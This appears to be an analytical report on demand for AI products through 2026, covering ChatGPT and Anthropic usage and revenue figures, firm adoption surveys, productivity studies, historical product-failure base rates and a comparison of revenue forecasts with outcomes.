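Dishonesty about AI can also put buyers off. In *AI-washing* (2025), about 400 people judged firms that did or did not use AI and did or did not claim to. Attitudes averaged 2.12 toward a firm that falsely denied using AI and 3.39 toward one that truthfully said it used none, a large gap of 0.97 standard deviations. Falsely claiming to use AI did little harm. Purchase intention was 2.22 for a firm that did so and 2.04 for one that really used AI, a difference that chance could explain. A company worried by Cicek's result could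 avoid mentioning AI on the box, but it would be unwise to deny using it.

A label can also change some judgments without changing others. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*, showed a news article about a proposed policy to a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. Readers who saw an AI label thought the article was less accurate and were less interested in the policy. But they supported the policy just as much and were no more worried about misinformation in general. Making the use of AI more prominent reduced the drop in perceived accuracy.

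All these experiments measured opinions or intentions rather than purchases. They support the modest claim that the word "AI" puts some people off some products. This effect could matter to a firm wording its packaging, but it is much smaller than the shortfalls at Quibi or Iridium.

### Disliking AI and using it

Surveys of the American public show much stronger feelings about AI than the labelling experiments do. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup asked a different question and found a trend in the other direction. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024.

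People can be uneasy about a technology and still want its help. In the same Pew survey, 73% of adults said they would let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities, and that must include many of the half who were worried. In late 2024, Gallup asked about six common kinds of product that use AI, including navigation apps, streaming services and online shops. Nearly everyone had used at least one in the past week, but almost two-thirds did not realise they were using AI.

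Part of the gap comes from the questions. Pew's first question is about AI in society, and someone can fear for other people's jobs while using a chatbot to write a letter. Weigel and colleagues found that a person's attitude towards using a product themselves was the best single predictor of readiness to adopt it, with a correlation of 0.53 across eight studies and 2,588 people. A forecaster who wants to know whether people will use an AI tutor should ask them about using one rather than about AI in general.

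However, people using a product without choosing it is a poor sign of demand, as it was with 3D television. People who don't realise they are using AI haven't chosen it, so their use isn't evidence that their dislike of AI is shallow.

The roadside stalls that sold genetically modified fruit come closer to a proper test, because shoppers spent their own money and could choose other fruit. Germans bought the modified fruit far more often than their answers to a questionnaire suggested, and it sold best when it was cheaper than the rest. If buyers treat AI the same way, dislike of it will reduce sales most for products that cost as much as a rival without AI, or more, and work no better.

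## How many people use and pay for AI

The fruit stall tests measured what shoppers bought rather than what they said they would buy, and there is now a lot of similar data for AI. OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week and more than 100 million pay for it. None of the products that consumers refused came close to those numbers.

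But someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a weekly user, and a subscriber may pay less than it costs the company to answer their questions. The evidence that people try AI is overwhelming, but there is less evidence on whether they use it out of habit or pay what it costs to provide, and that evidence is harder to interpret.

### ChatGPT's users and subscribers

About one in seven people in the world now uses ChatGPT in a given week, and about one in twelve of those users is on a paid plan. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. Several news outlets compared those figures with the latest ones, and ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026) concluded that the number of paying subscribers had doubled in about ten months.

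That comparison is wrong because February's 50 million covered only consumers, while December's 100 million includes business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, citing Business Insider's account of the briefing). OpenAI separately reported more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to Search Engine Land. Adding them brings the February total to about 59 million, so the number of paying users grew by about 70%.

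| Date | Weekly users | Paying users | Who the paying count covers | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 700 million | About 35 million | Consumers | 5% |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million | Over 50 million | Consumers | 5.6% |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million | About 59 million | Consumers and businesses | 6.6% |
| December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion | Over 100 million | Consumers and businesses | 8.3% |

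OpenAI has not said how the 100 million paying users divide between consumers and businesses. If the number of business users had stayed at 9 million, about 91 million consumers would now be paying, or 7.6% of weekly users. If it had tripled to 27 million, about 73 million consumers would be paying, or 6.1%, only slightly above February's share. So the number of paying consumers has grown, but their share of weekly users may have barely changed.

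The July 2025 figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI Projects 220 Million Paying ChatGPT Users* (2025), which relays a report by The Information. OpenAI was then projecting that 8.5% of 2.6 billion weekly users, or about 220 million people, would subscribe by 2030. If that projection included business plans, the paying share has already nearly reached 8.5%. The number of paying users is about 45% of the projected 220 million.

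ChatGPT also has competitors with large audiences. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that in 2026, 30% of American internet users would use ChatGPT weekly, 21.8% would use Google's Gemini, and 5.4% would use Anthropic's Claude. Many people use more than one chatbot, so the three shares can't be added together.

### How often people use it, and how many leave

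The best public evidence on how habitually people use AI is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists. It reports that by July 2025 about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or a little under four per user per day. Most of the messages were unrelated to paid work.

The typical user may send fewer than the average of 26 messages a week. A tenth of Minitel terminals accounted for half of Minitel use, and if ChatGPT use were similarly concentrated, the heaviest tenth of users would average about 130 messages a week and everyone else about 14. Even 14 a week would be something of a habit, and much more frequent use than owners of 3D televisions made of the 3D feature.

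Cancellations are harder to see, because a count of current subscribers doesn't show how many people quit or how many joined to replace them. If 5% of subscribers had cancelled each month between February and December, about 36 million people would have left over the nine months, and OpenAI would have needed some 77 million new or returning subscribers to gain 41 million overall.

The two cases look identical in OpenAI's announcements but have different implications for the future. A company that loses 5% of its subscribers a month has to keep finding people who have not yet tried the paid version, and it eventually runs out of them. This is the most serious weakness in the evidence for a forecaster, because a subscription business can grow for several years before the problem shows.

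Net revenue retention measures what a firm's business customers from a year ago pay now, as a percentage of what they paid then. Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, estimates Anthropic's at about 900%, which means that those customers, as a group, now pay about nine times as much. A software firm would normally be pleased with 120%.

The measure counts customers who left as paying nothing, but large spending increases by a few others can hide those losses. If ten firms had each paid $100,000 and nine of them quit, the figure would still be 900% if the tenth now paid $9 million. Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated, though less than in this example. Sacra reports that the five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their share was falling, and was 21% in the third quarter.

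### Muse, Dots and what an account shows

The newest consumer AI products are personal agents, which use accounts the owner connects to do tasks such as sending e-mail, booking classes or buying things. Meta released one, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and it topped Apple's chart of free apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

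That is about 2.6% of the two countries' population in six weeks, already more than the 1.7% at which postwar household goods typically took off. The comparison favors Muse, because a refrigerator costs hundreds of dollars and a free account takes a few minutes to set up. The number still shows that people had heard of Muse, were curious, and were willing to give Meta a chance.

It doesn't show how many people came back. If Muse did as badly as the Rabbit R1, which about one owner in twenty used on a given day, it would have 500,000 daily users. If it did as well as Meta's Quest headsets, up to 5 million people would still be using it in the spring. Rabbit and Quest owners had paid for their devices, which probably made them more likely to keep using them, but nobody has to carry or wear Muse. A count of weekly users after six months, or of tasks completed per user, would resolve most of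 the uncertainty about how many people keep using it.

OpenAI's rival product, Dots, launched the same month, at first only for people on its $100-a-month plan. On 2 December OpenAI opened it to the $20 plan. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agents can watch for a price cut on a television and start a refund request once the owner approves.

Few people seem to let AI handle their money so far. 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, puts AI's share of payments on Black Friday, the busy American shopping day in late November, at under 1%. This was a few days before Dots reached the $20 plan and less than three months after Muse came out, so the figure is a starting point and shouldn't be read as consumer refusal.

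### OpenAI's revenue: from consumers to companies

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that the company's revenue split was "60-40" in favour of consumers at the start of 2026. By April, businesses were providing more than 40% of revenue, and Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's revenue chief, expected them to provide as much as consumers by the end of the year (Dresser, 2026, *The next phase of enterprise AI*).

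OpenAI's business revenue had passed its consumer revenue by August, according to a person who attended the shareholders' meeting where Friar announced it, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Total revenue rose 20% from June to July, while business revenue rose 32%. If the two sides were equal in July, consumer revenue must have grown by about 10% that month. Business revenue therefore moved ahead because it grew very fast, not because consumers were leaving.

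OpenAI's run rate, one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $40 billion by then, about twice the level of a year earlier. Its actual revenue over those twelve months was lower, and would have been about $29 billion if the run rate had climbed steadily from $20 billion.

Advertising brought in very little of this. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February, and six months later they were approaching a run rate of $1 billion, about 2.5% of the total. That is about a dollar a year for each of the roughly one billion people who used ChatGPT without paying. If some 70 million consumers were paying in August, a little under $20 billion of consumer revenue a year comes to about $270 per subscriber.

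Adverts had been running for only half a year, so a dollar may be a poor guide to what free users will eventually bring in. Still, over a billion users like ChatGPT enough to return each week but contribute almost nothing towards OpenAI's costs.

Iridium also ended up with business customers, but after consumers had rejected its phones, whereas OpenAI's business sales overtook its consumer sales while both were rising. This shift means the finances of the largest AI companies depend less than before on what households will pay and more on what businesses will pay.

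### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic relied more heavily on business customers from the start. EMARKETER reports that 80% of its business comes from companies. Its revenue grew faster than OpenAI's, even though only one in twenty American internet users was forecast to use Claude each week. It sells no advertising and earns its money from subscriptions and metered use, where customers pay for the amount of text or code its models process.

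Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, then $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone and $11.6 billion in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, writes that an amended filing reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

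Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000, and Sacra attributes 74% of revenue in the year to September 2026 to customers of that size. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person on Claude's company plan who doesn't write code. That is up to almost four times the price of a $20 consumer subscription, but too little to build a business of $17 billion a quarter quickly. Programming accounts for much of the rest of the revenue.

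Some of these customers resell AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and coding-tool companies pay AI companies for models and charge programmers for the tools. A reseller's spending reflects final demand only if its customers pay enough to cover it. This is a milder version of the problem with Nvidia's revenue.

Corporate buyers have also become more careful. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were pushing back against their AI bills, and one person it quoted thought that some free, openly available models were as good. In August, Friar told OpenAI's shareholders that customers had stopped letting staff run up open-ended bills and were asking what they got for the money. OpenAI responded with price cuts and a model that was 54% more efficient at coding tasks.

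Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the quarter after that Axios report, so the complaints were about value for money and weren't a refusal to buy.

### How many firms use AI

Official statistics put the share of firms using AI well below what one might expect from the revenue figures. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. Until late 2025 it asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in the autumn of 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau then asked about use in any part of the business, and the share jumped to around 17%. As with ChatGPT's subscriber count, much of that jump came from a broader definition.

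In the European Union, Eurostat found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share was 55%.

These surveys count firms, so a bakery with four staff counts as much in the American figure as a bank with 40,000. Most firms are small, and small firms adopt less, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is much higher than 17% or 20%. A firm can also answer yes because one employee uses a chatbot, or no when half its staff use ChatGPT without telling it. The surveys measure the trend more reliably than the level, provided the question stays the same.

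Payment records avoid some of these problems, because people don't keep paying for long for a subscription they bought by accident. Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards, tracks which AI firms its customers pay. Axios reported that in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI on this measure for the first time. Ramp's customers are probably younger and more interested in technology than the average firm, so its data are better evidence of which AI supplier is ahead than of how many firms buy AI.

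### Whether firms outside technology gain from it

In October 2026, an economist at the investment firm Apollo argued that AI had brought no financial payoff outside the technology industry. If that is true and remains true, the finance departments that now provide most of OpenAI's revenue will eventually cut their spending.

Studies of particular jobs have found productivity gains. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gave some of them an AI assistant earlier than others. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced agents gained most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

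Both findings can be true. Suppose customer support makes up 5% of a firm's costs. If its support agents become 15% more productive, the firm needs 13% fewer hours of their work and saves about 0.65% of its total costs. It has to pay for the software out of that saving, and competition may force it to pass some of the saving on to customers. An investor would probably not notice the effect on the firm's profits.

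*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to change with official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the study found no change in their earnings or recorded hours and ruled out an effect of more than 1%.

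The customer-support workers used a tool that their employer had built into their job, while many of the Danes used a general chatbot as they saw fit. Both studies measured models far weaker than those of late 2026, which can work alone on software tasks for hours. Their results therefore show the minimum that AI can do for a firm, though firms may get less from it in practice.

The Apollo argument also has a problem of scale. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue at an annual rate of roughly $110 billion. If customers outside technology paid half of that and gained twice what they spent, their net gain would be about $55 billion a year worldwide, while American companies alone make around $4 trillion a year in profits. A gain or loss of that size would be easy to miss in aggregate profits.

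The lack of a visible payoff is therefore weak evidence that firms are wasting their money. Rising spending is also weak evidence that the money is well spent, because a manager who fears falling behind may buy AI first and check later whether it pays off. Friar's remark about customers who now look at cost suggests that firms have started checking. Renewals over the next year or two will be a better test, because the people deciding will have seen the results.

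### Who covers the cost

Dividing the revenue in Anthropic's accounts by its operating costs gives a rough estimate of how much of the cost of providing AI its customers covered. Those operating costs include running the models for customers, developing new ones and paying staff.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Share of operating costs that customers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
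| First | $4.7 billion | Loss of about $1.7 billion | 74% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | 109% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | 97% |

The improvement since 2025 is large. In the first quarter of that year Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar it took in, and by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the return to a loss to $5 billion of computing that the company had to rent at short notice. A firm that loses money because it can't get enough capacity to meet demand has a very different problem from Iridium's. (Anthropic's reported net loss for the first half, $80.7 billion, was mostly an accounting charge for notes that convert into shares, and has no bearing on what customers pay.)

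These figures exclude the much larger sums Anthropic has promised to spend in future, but they show that business customers already pay close to the full current cost of a leading AI company, including research.

OpenAI is further from that point. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. Even if OpenAI took in a full $40 billion over the year, it would spend about $85 billion, so customers would cover less than half of its spending. Part of the cash it burns pays for research and for capacity it will use later, and part pays for serving the billion people who use ChatGPT for free.

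In November Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called OpenAI's Dots agents "compute-heavy" and said that bringing them to most users would need a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI then began sending simpler tasks to cheaper models. One of its new models does the harder everyday tasks at about one-seventh the cost of the previous model, and with it OpenAI offered Dots at $20 a month.

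The delay was a supply problem. OpenAI was willing to sell Dots to anyone at $100 a month but couldn't yet afford to at $20. Falling costs of this kind eventually made the fax machine and video calling successful too, but that took decades, compared with about two months for Dots.

OpenAI may still be losing money on many $20 subscribers. A price that attracts 100 million people is evidence only that they want the product at that price. If OpenAI had to charge what its heaviest users cost, some subscribers would go back to the free version or to a competitor, though nobody outside the company can say how many.

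### Use that people did not choose

Several of the largest user counts in AI come from features added to products people already used. Google puts AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its search results, and in July 2025 it reported that they had 2 billion monthly users. That figure includes everyone who was shown a summary after a search, even those who scrolled past it.

The same thing happens at work. OpenAI has switched Dots on by default for companies with its Enterprise plan, so an employee can become a user of Dots without asking for it. If OpenAI later announces how many people have Dots, the number will include these employees, much as sales of 3D televisions included households that only wanted a good screen.

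Companies can also bundle AI into products people already buy, so that customers count as paying for AI even if they didn't choose it. In January 2025 Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to its household Microsoft 365 office software and raised the price. In Australia the personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft that October, alleging that it had misled roughly 2.7 million customers. A plan without Copilot was still available at the old price, but according to the regulator, customers learned of it only if they began to cancel.

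Companies could buy Microsoft's office software without Copilot, which Microsoft sold to them as a separate add-on for about $30 per person per month. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that it had 15 million paid Copilot seats, or 3.3% of its roughly 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats. This low share doesn't mean that few companies used AI, because many could have been using ChatGPT or Claude instead.

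## What the historical rates imply for forecasts of AI use and revenue

Buyers have rejected some AI products, such as the Humane pin, and adopted others on a scale that no rejected product approached. A single failure rate for AI would average these two groups together. Splitting the question into three forecasts is more useful, since any one of them can come true without the others.

### Abandonment, a consumer plateau and a revenue shortfall

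The most drastic forecast is that people will stop using AI. The relevant evidence is whether people kept using products after trying them. Half of Webvan's customers never ordered again, and more than half of Quest headsets were out of use within six months, whereas ChatGPT's weekly users are still increasing after four years. Mass products can lose their users later, as the fax machine and Minitel did, but those users left for something better. The replacement for today's chatbots would probably be another AI system, so OpenAI could lose its customers without people giving up on AI. No count of past technologies shows how often people abandon a product this widely used, but a few per cent over ten years seems a generous guess.

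In a consumer plateau, people keep using AI, but household spending on it levels off below what the companies forecast. The most relevant evidence for forecasting a plateau is the failure rates for new products and markets, which run from about 40% to 80%, and the sales records of household goods.

OpenAI's figures suggest that consumer spending may already have paused. If businesses and consumers were each paying about $20 billion a year in July, businesses had been paying about $15 billion a year in June. OpenAI says its business run rate doubled in the third quarter (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Doubling from June's $15 billion would put it at about $30 billion by the end of September, leaving consumers with about $20 billion of the roughly $50 billion total, the same as in July. The total was still roughly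 $50 billion at the end of November. This inference is rough because OpenAI does not publish the split and may have measured the doubling from a different month.

In a revenue shortfall, total revenue grows but misses what investors planned for. The British railways and the fibre-optic networks are the closest precedents, because investors in both lost heavily while use kept growing. OpenAI now has a milder version of this problem. Its $50 billion run rate is about 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of around $62 billion. The company had already cut $20 billion from its 2026 revenue forecast in October, according to *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink* (Wilkins, 2026).

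### Whether AI belongs with the refused technologies

The first argument for putting AI in this class is its funding. International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts corporate investment in AI at $582 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. But the refused products were heavily funded because the admission rule required it, and railways, mobile phones and the internet were heavily funded too. Large investments are therefore weak evidence about whether people want the product, though they do raise the revenue that AI companies need.

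AI also has a powerful story, which helped it score 8 out of 8 on Goldfarb and Kirsch's bubble scale. Aeroplanes and radio had powerful stories too, and both found mass markets. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, a scholar of technology studies argues that hype mainly gets people to experiment, and that they then trust their own experience and stop using products that disappoint them. If that is right, hype can explain why people tried ChatGPT in 2023 but not why they still use it.

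Half of American adults are more worried than excited about AI, but this feeling is mostly Western. In a poll of 34 countries that The Economist commissioned in September 2026, nearly nine in ten people in Nigeria and Vietnam said that AI would improve their lives (Parekh 2026, *AI: Loved Abroad, Doubted and Resisted at Home*). This is more reassuring for forecasts of use than for forecasts of revenue, because a $20 subscription costs far more, relative to income, in Nigeria than in France.

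The last argument for inclusion, the failure of the Humane pin and the Rabbit R1, is poor evidence against AI in general because both gadgets lost partly to ChatGPT, another AI product. Their failure shows that a company can fail to sell AI in a form people don't want.

Supporters of AI point to its mass use within four years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, dispute what that proves. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish access to a capability from use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave its users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began picking the right model automatically. OpenAI got people to use a valuable feature by changing the product, much as dishwasher makers got around reluctant families by selling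 to house builders.

People can try AI for free, which removes one of the most common handicaps of products that consumers refused. Free access also inflates the number of users, since more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing. Falling prices can also raise use without raising revenue. If the price of a task halves, customers must buy twice as many tasks to keep revenue constant. So far they have bought far more than that, but revenue falls if prices drop faster than use grows, as happened to the companies that laid fibre.

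Business buyers are a better reason to keep AI out of the reference class, because base rates for consumer products don't apply to about half of OpenAI's revenue or most of Anthropic's. According to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, 44% of American firms in Ramp's payment records paid for AI tools in 2025, up from 5% in 2023, though those records probably lean towards firms keen on technology. But businesses also reject products. Airlines turned down Concorde, and in one survey the failure rate was 35% for business equipment, not far below the 45% for consumer goods.

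Finally, AI keeps improving, whereas a Segway bought in 2002 did not get faster. This is an advantage, similar to the fall in computing costs that made forecasts about computers come true. But rivals and free versions improve too. Several early testers said publicly that they disliked GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, and one of them recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for programming. Forlini also reports that Google's newest model is taking market share. Improvement therefore protects AI as a category much better than it protects any one company's sales.

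On these arguments, each forecast belongs to a different reference class. Machine help with mental work has too many regular users to count as a function that consumers refused. Forecasts for a new AI product, such as a personal agent or AI glasses, should start from the failure rates of other new consumer products. AI companies' revenue plans should be compared with those of railway and fibre companies, where popular services did not prevent losses.

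### AI beside refrigerators and video recorders

Sales of household goods introduced after the Second World War took off at 1.7% penetration on average, and sales of new goods began to fall when about 30% to 34% of people had them. Where AI falls on this path depends on who counts as a user.

| Measure | Penetration | Nearest stage for household goods |
|---|---|---|
| People paying for ChatGPT, as a share of the world's population | About 1.2% | Just before takeoff |
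| People using ChatGPT weekly, as a share of the world's population | About 14% | Rapid growth |
| Weekly ChatGPT users among American internet users (2026 forecast) | 30% | Start of the slowdown |

Excluding children and China, where OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT, raises the figure in the top row to around 2%. A forecaster who used the bottom row would expect American growth to stall about now, while one who used the top row would expect most of the growth in paid use to be still ahead.

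The difference in speed also makes the historical rates harder to apply to AI. Household goods took an average of six years to take off and another eight or nine before growth slowed, while ChatGPT had a mass audience within months. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in the field, compares AI with technologies from electricity to the internet and concludes that it has spread faster than most.

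Narayanan and Kapoor think that such comparisons mislead. They criticize a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook, Spotify and Netflix. They argue that the other services had reasons to grow more slowly, since social networks are of little use until friends join, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT's growth then slowed, to about 200 million users a year later, and that Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, also grew very fast but turned out "something of a dud". Their criticism of the chart is sound, but later growth has weakened both examples. Meta reported more than 400 million monthly Threads users in August 2025, and ChatGPT has grown sixfold since it had 200 million.

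Refrigerators are a poor comparison for a different reason. Their sales fall once most households have one, whereas a subscription business keeps its revenue without new customers as long as existing ones stay. Suppose a service has 100 million subscribers and signs up 50 million a year, then suffers the average saddle, a 29% fall in sign-ups, to about 35 million a year. If nobody cancels, the number of subscribers still grows by about 35% that year. If 40 million cancel, it shrinks by about 5 million. Appliance sales records can't help a forecaster choose between these cases because they don't include cancellation rates.

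Penetration also doesn't measure growth in spending per customer, which accounted for much of Anthropic's growth. The averages for household goods include only products that succeeded, so AI's similarity to them at 14% penetration can't show that it will also reach 70%.

### What mass paid use does to the odds

A forecaster can combine the historical failure rates with the evidence of paid use by applying Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability. Let p be the chance of failure before looking at the evidence, and let k be how many times likelier the evidence is among eventual successes than among eventual failures. The revised chance of failure is

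p / (p + (1 − p)k)

If mass paid use within four years is five times as likely among eventual successes as among eventual failures (k = 5), then seeing it lowers a 40% chance of failure to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 5), or about 12%. It lowers an 80% chance of failure to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 5), or about 44%.

The factor of five is an assumption with some rough support in the historical cases. If a product that eventually succeeds has a one-in-six chance of taking off each year, about 52% of successes take off within four years. Of the ten refused products described earlier, only one, 3D television, sold to a mass market in that time. The ratio of 52% to 10% is about five. But ten famous failures are a very small sample, and counting Meta's headsets as a second case would halve the ratio.

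| How many times likelier mass paid use is among successes | Starting from 10% | Starting from 40% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 67% |
| 5 | 2% | 12% | 44% |
| 10 | 1% | 6% | 29% |

The 10% column starts from the low end of the rough range for outright consumer refusal. The starting rate matters about as much as the factor, and historical data do not establish either one precisely.

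The result concerns the consumer plateau, because the starting rates describe how often new consumer products and markets fall short of a forecast, and the evidence is that people are paying. It could apply, for example, to OpenAI's 2025 projection of 220 million paying users by 2030. OpenAI had about 35 million subscribers when it made that projection, so the growth to 100 million since then is mostly new information. But some of that growth was already visible in 2025, which is a reason to use a factor below five.

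Paid use is also less informative about a product's future if the seller will have to raise prices later, as OpenAI may have to do for its heaviest users. Webvan had 750,000 active customers, but many of them paid prices that did not cover its costs.

Updating again for free trials, low prices and constant improvement would also be a mistake, because these are largely why so many people subscribe. Counting them separately, with another factor of five, would cut the 40% starting rate to below 3% without any new information.

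The same calculation overstates the risk of abandonment, because most of the failures in the historical counts were much milder than abandonment. It understates the risk of a revenue shortfall, because investors had already seen the mass use when they made their 2026 plans and raised their targets accordingly. Mass use therefore does little to predict whether AI companies will meet those targets, and the factor should be close to one. A starting rate between 40% and 80% remains reasonable for that forecast.

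### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known argument that AI's effects will take decades is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they regard as transformative. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations, and argue that each happens at its own speed. Factories, for example, had to reorganise their work before they benefited from electric motors.

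They present this as their median expectation, without probabilities. They also say that impacts will come slowly even if capabilities improve fast, so a disappointing model should not count as evidence for the theory, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. This is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test within a few years. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows one exception, a discontinuity such as AI systems that improve themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects.

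Their most useful evidence is about how much people use AI at work. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that each assisted hour saves about 15 minutes.

Revenue can grow very fast even when diffusion is slow in this sense. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is extraordinary for two young companies, yet it equals only about 0.1% of world GDP.

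### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence. According to a prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, the panel forecast that generative AI would assist 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030.

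The first of those figures was already too low, since the share was 5.7% in August 2025 in the St. Louis Fed's survey, the measure the panel was forecasting. Traders on the prediction market nevertheless gave a 52% chance that the share would still be below 10% in 2027.

Even the panel's 18% implies a modest economic effect. If AI saves 15 minutes per assisted hour, American workers would save 4.5% of their time by 2030, or less than 1% a year. American employers pay their staff roughly $15 trillion a year, so that time would be worth about $675 billion. If AI companies could charge a third of that, they would collect about $225 billion a year from American employers. The third is a guess, and AI may also do work that firms would never have paid people to do, but the estimate is still a useful benchmark for revenue forecasts.

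### Revenue forecasts against outcomes

Outside forecasters have mostly been too cautious about revenue. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet their median revenue forecast was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real one was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion.

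In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2025), the actual total was higher than forecasters expected. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who writes Planned Obsolescence, predicted $17 billion. Nine Metaculus users did little better. Their median was $18.2 billion, and the actual total was above the middle half of their estimates. Cotra noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people overestimate how useful AI will be.

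| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | Run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Ajeya Cotra, December 2024 | The same | $17 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | The same | $18.2 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Timothy B. Lee | Anthropic's revenue in 2026 | $15 billion | $33.3 billion by September |
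| Timothy B. Lee | OpenAI's revenue in 2026 | $30 billion | Probably $35–40 billion |
| Ajeya Cotra | Run rate of the three companies, December 2026 | $110 billion | $118–150 billion in November, without xAI |
| OpenAI's internal target | Its own run rate, November 2026 | About $62 billion | $50 billion |

The forecasts by Lee, a technology journalist, come from *AI Forecasting*. The low end of the range in Cotra's row for 2026 adds OpenAI's $50 billion to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and the high end does the same after another quarter of 47% growth for Anthropic. Cotra gave a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and the same chance of more than $300 billion.

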